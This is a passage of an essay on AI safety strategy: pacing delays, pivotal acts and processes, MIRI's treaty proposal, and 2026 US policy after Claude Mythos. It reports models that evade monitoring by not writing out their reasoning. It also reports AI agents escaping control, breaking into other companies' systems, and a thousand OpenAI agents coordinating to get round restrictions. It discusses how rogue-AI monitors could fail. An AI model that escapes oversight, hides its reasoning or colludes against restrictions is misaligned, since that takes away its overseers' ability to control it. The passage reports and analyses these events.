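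Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. The best AI methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the AI human ideas to start from didn't help it. This shows that AI can already do some useful alignment research quickly and without much guidance. It doesn't show that AI is better than a team working for months, because eight hours is a short time for a research project.

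These problems suited the experiment because benchmarks could measure them. The same paper contrasts them with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, where people can't easily tell whether a solution works and an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". So far the evidence supports both Christiano and Kosoy, because AI does speed up alignment research, most clearly the part that people can score.

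Whether fixes of this kind carry over to new situations is less certain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reported some success with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Lindsey, writing in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic. His *Interpretability team priorities update* said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

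Lindsey also reports that models are getting harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This weakens Christiano's argument from checking, at least when people check an AI by reading its reasoning. It is also a likely way for many layers of protection to fail together.

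Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle the matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### The six-week delay

If safety research can't keep up, developers can also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. This is one executive's judgement rather than a measurement, but his company already uses AI for alignment research, and he still doesn't think safety work is keeping pace.

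On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage in building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

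| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait for every new model | With 60 to 90 days, the same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | With 60 days, superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

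The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect of one week would be a small fraction of the six-week delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model, though researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It excludes any benefit from work Anthropic could do in the six weeks to improve its security or the alignment of the next model. The estimate doesn't prove that small measures can't add up, but it shows that a measure can sound substantial and still contribute very little, which was Arnold's worry. Amodei hoped pacing might provide an "extra year or two", and three days is less than 1% of one year.

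Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping with the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so he wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal.

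## Who should act: Critch's objection and the replies

Lifland wants governments, rather than one AI company with a very powerful system, to stop the race. Andrew Critch argued for something similar in 2022 in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He objects to the plan behind the term's popular sense, in which the first developer of a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, but not to Arbital's definition. By force he means anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. That includes sabotage and blackmail, but also flooding the media with AI-written campaigns against a competitor, even if nobody gets hurt. Uploading fifty willing researchers, an entry on Yudkowsky's list, doesn't involve this kind of force, so Critch's objection doesn't apply to it.

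Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware, and at least a dozen insisted when pressed that they weren't joking. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI and kill everyone.

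Critch accepts both premises, except that where the argument says "the group" lets other projects continue, he would say "the world" does. With that change, the premises show only that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects. That could be a government or a coalition of governments. He expects a developer to discover other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the developer doesn't have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

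Critch doesn't rule out destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet. He thinks humanity should develop a way to do it that spares the people nearby. But he doesn't want AGI developers to plan it, partly because the AGI they used might be misaligned in ways they hadn't noticed.

### Harm from the intention alone

Critch also argues that the plan does damage even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They will find it hard to work with other institutions, and as the company grows they will start to suspect new colleagues of disloyalty. If they build something powerful, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

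Competitors will hear about the plan, if only because staff change jobs. They will fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, decide that the winner takes everything, and accept more risk to reach AGI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because an employee who would break into other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI.

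In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to impose its will on everyone else. The company is supposed to use this power for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but it could just as easily dictate a new world order. Existing states would therefore be right to see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects a much more effective response from them than Yudkowsky does. He also thinks preferring this route to ordinary political influence takes extreme confidence that politics will fail. Restricting powerful computers by law would be an unusual success, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

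One commenter on Critch's sequel thought a company's initial attitude toward pivotal acts would hardly matter. Once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would talk it out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Competitors could foresee this, so the company's earlier opinions wouldn't make them race any harder. This argument holds only if competitors trust the company to align its AGI, and to do so with something they can accept. Frightened competitors are unlikely to trust it that much, and the trouble with hiring would start years before there was an AGI to consult.

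Bensinger worried instead that Critch was making pivotal acts harder to discuss. Someone who thinks humanity probably won't need one might still see a 10% chance that it will, and a taboo would leave people unprepared in that case. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", being less likely to cause harm oneself and reducing harm overall. When the US drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a company that gives up on pivotal acts may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave everyone more exposed to disasters caused by others.

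Whether a 10% chance that an act will be necessary justifies preparing for one depends on how much harm the preparation does in the other 90% of cases. If years of preparation would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points when an act is necessary, they would add two points to the overall chance. The preparation is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.2 points to the risk when no act is needed. Discussion among researchers might well add less than that, but a company that hires people and makes plans for an attack could easily add more. Critch's argument is mainly about companies.

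### The "AI immune system"

Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course. He calls the result a pivotal outcome, but he objects to one person, institution or AI producing all of it. His example of such an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of emitters can physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

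This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies shared the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier in one respect because nobody has to fear that a single group will remake the world without asking. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it, and he asks readers to assume that the immune system would work.

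In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. In his view, Critch's proposal sounded less frightening because it was vague, and nobody could tell whether it was less frightening until Critch filled in the details.

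Other commenters tried to fill some of them in. One, who had worked on secure hardware and software, thought engineers could protect the monitoring system fairly well. The computers that inspect internet traffic could send only short alerts in a fixed format, and a person would check each alert before anyone acted on it. The commenter thought it would be harder to know what to look for, because they doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behavior. A false alarm could also lead one country to attack equipment in another.

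A second commenter said that an imprecise detector either shuts down harmless computers or misses rogue AIs, while a precise one has to keep up with new kinds of AI. Its makers must either update it constantly, which gives an attacker a way to compromise it, or get it right the first time and never change it.

These problems count against the immune system more than against pivotal processes in general, because Critch used the example to show who might act and hadn't worked it out as a plan. But Yudkowsky's point about coercion applies to any process that has to cover the whole world. If one country can opt out and build AGI, the others must either force it to stop or accept the risk.

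### Whether anyone can persuade the institutions

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought Critch had misunderstood the people he was criticizing. Those people imagine a world like the present one, in which they fear extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that stopping AGI is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. On this view, the advocates are much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and getting governments to act on it, but they aren't making a logical mistake.

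Critch seems correct that the two premises don't imply the conclusion. Adding a third premise, that nobody else will act in time, makes the conclusion much harder to reject. The argument is then about whether that premise is true, which is a political question.

Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anyone's support, and someone who already ruled the world wouldn't need the superintelligence, but any realistic plan needs some of both abilities. The same commenter thought that a shock, such as a pandemic or a startling new AI, can change politicians' priorities without making them any wiser, and that this helps people who have proposals ready.

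Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2% to 5% chance that it will be pivotal processes. One of his critics gave the same range for pivotal acts that people plan as such. Bensinger suggested that each side encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

### A halt enforced by states

Yudkowsky and his colleagues have since put much more effort into persuading governments. One of the main points of MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

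*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how a halt could work. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations used.

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
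| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as it allows. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so narrow AI for cancer research would presumably continue too. The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking down existing AI chips and prohibiting anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

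The coalition would also ban research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

This closely resembles a pivotal process, since many governments would each do part of the work and no AGI would be involved. It also supplies much of the detail Yudkowsky found missing from Critch's example, including the unpleasant parts. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, and intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. If a country kept building superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

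On Arbital, Yudkowsky classified a single world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Such a government might never stop the most dangerous technology if it only monitored them. The MIRI proposal is narrower because it leaves states in place and monitors only AI, but it may be more clearly pivotal because it is meant to last until people can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. That would satisfy Bensinger's requirement that people be able to extend a delay for as long as they need.

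The proposal shares the world government's main drawback, which is that officials could abuse the powers it gives them. It admits this but argues that the present course is worse. It predicts that if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people will control it. It also admits that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist yet, so it suggests starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. It doesn't provide what the commenter wanted, a way to make the United Nations care.

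### Mythos and the White House

Events in 2026 tested Critch's expectation that a developer could get governments to act by showing them what its AI can do. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged the model too dangerous for the public and gave it only to selected firms for defensive work. An Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill (2026) that, before this restricted release, the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's hacking abilities. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve convened Wall Street executives to discuss the danger.

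The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety policies. By early May, it was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, told reporters that models that create vulnerabilities should have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) gives Mythos as the example of what the order would cover.

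Mythos was not the only influence on the executive order. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said officials were already working on a separate plan to test models before government agencies used them. But *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos, and the timing fits. A government that disliked regulation issued the order about two months after the demonstration, which is the best evidence so far for Critch's mechanism.

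The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was weak. Trump signed it on 2 June, after technology executives had objected to an earlier draft. It invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 in the draft. Trump opens the order by praising the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". CSIS concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little.

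Ten days later the government took a much harder line when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company responded by switching both off for everyone. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

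Officials may have had another motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported a suspicion that the administration wasn't seriously alarmed and was using the law to punish a company it disliked. Critch had imagined neutral outsiders weighing the evidence, and this government was hardly neutral towards Anthropic.

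On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the "voluntary" arrangement is now effectively a licensing system, and he worries that a president could secretly favor one company or political party over another. In October the government still hadn't published its rules, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the rules covered.

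The demonstration got a reluctant government to act, but the action had little to do with the danger in Critch's premises. The officials were worried about people using AI to break into computers. Their controls limit who may use a finished model, but don't stop a company from training a more dangerous one and running it internally. The demonstration also made Mythos more desirable. CSIS reports that federal agencies and companies around the world scrambled to get access to it.

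The June order is better evidence for Christiano's view that governments would respond strongly to a company that threatened them. The Commerce Department needed no new law to get a leading developer to withdraw its best models. A company with a decisive strategic advantage might not have obeyed, but it would first have had to gain that advantage without a government stopping it.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

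On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that comes much closer to what MIRI wants. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

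No company had persuaded Sanders and Casar by demonstrating its AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites a series of accidents in which, by the companies' own admission, AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their control and broke into other companies' systems. In one incident, which became public in July, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The bill therefore fits the commenter's idea about shocks better than it fits Critch's mechanism, though both depend on outsiders changing their minds in response to new evidence.

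The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broader than MIRI's. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. MIRI's researchers use the word only for AI substantially smarter than people at everything. On a strict reading, the bill could prohibit some models that people already use, while the MIRI agreement would leave existing models available.

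Even if Congress passed the bill, it would bind only the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, but other governments would still have to agree.
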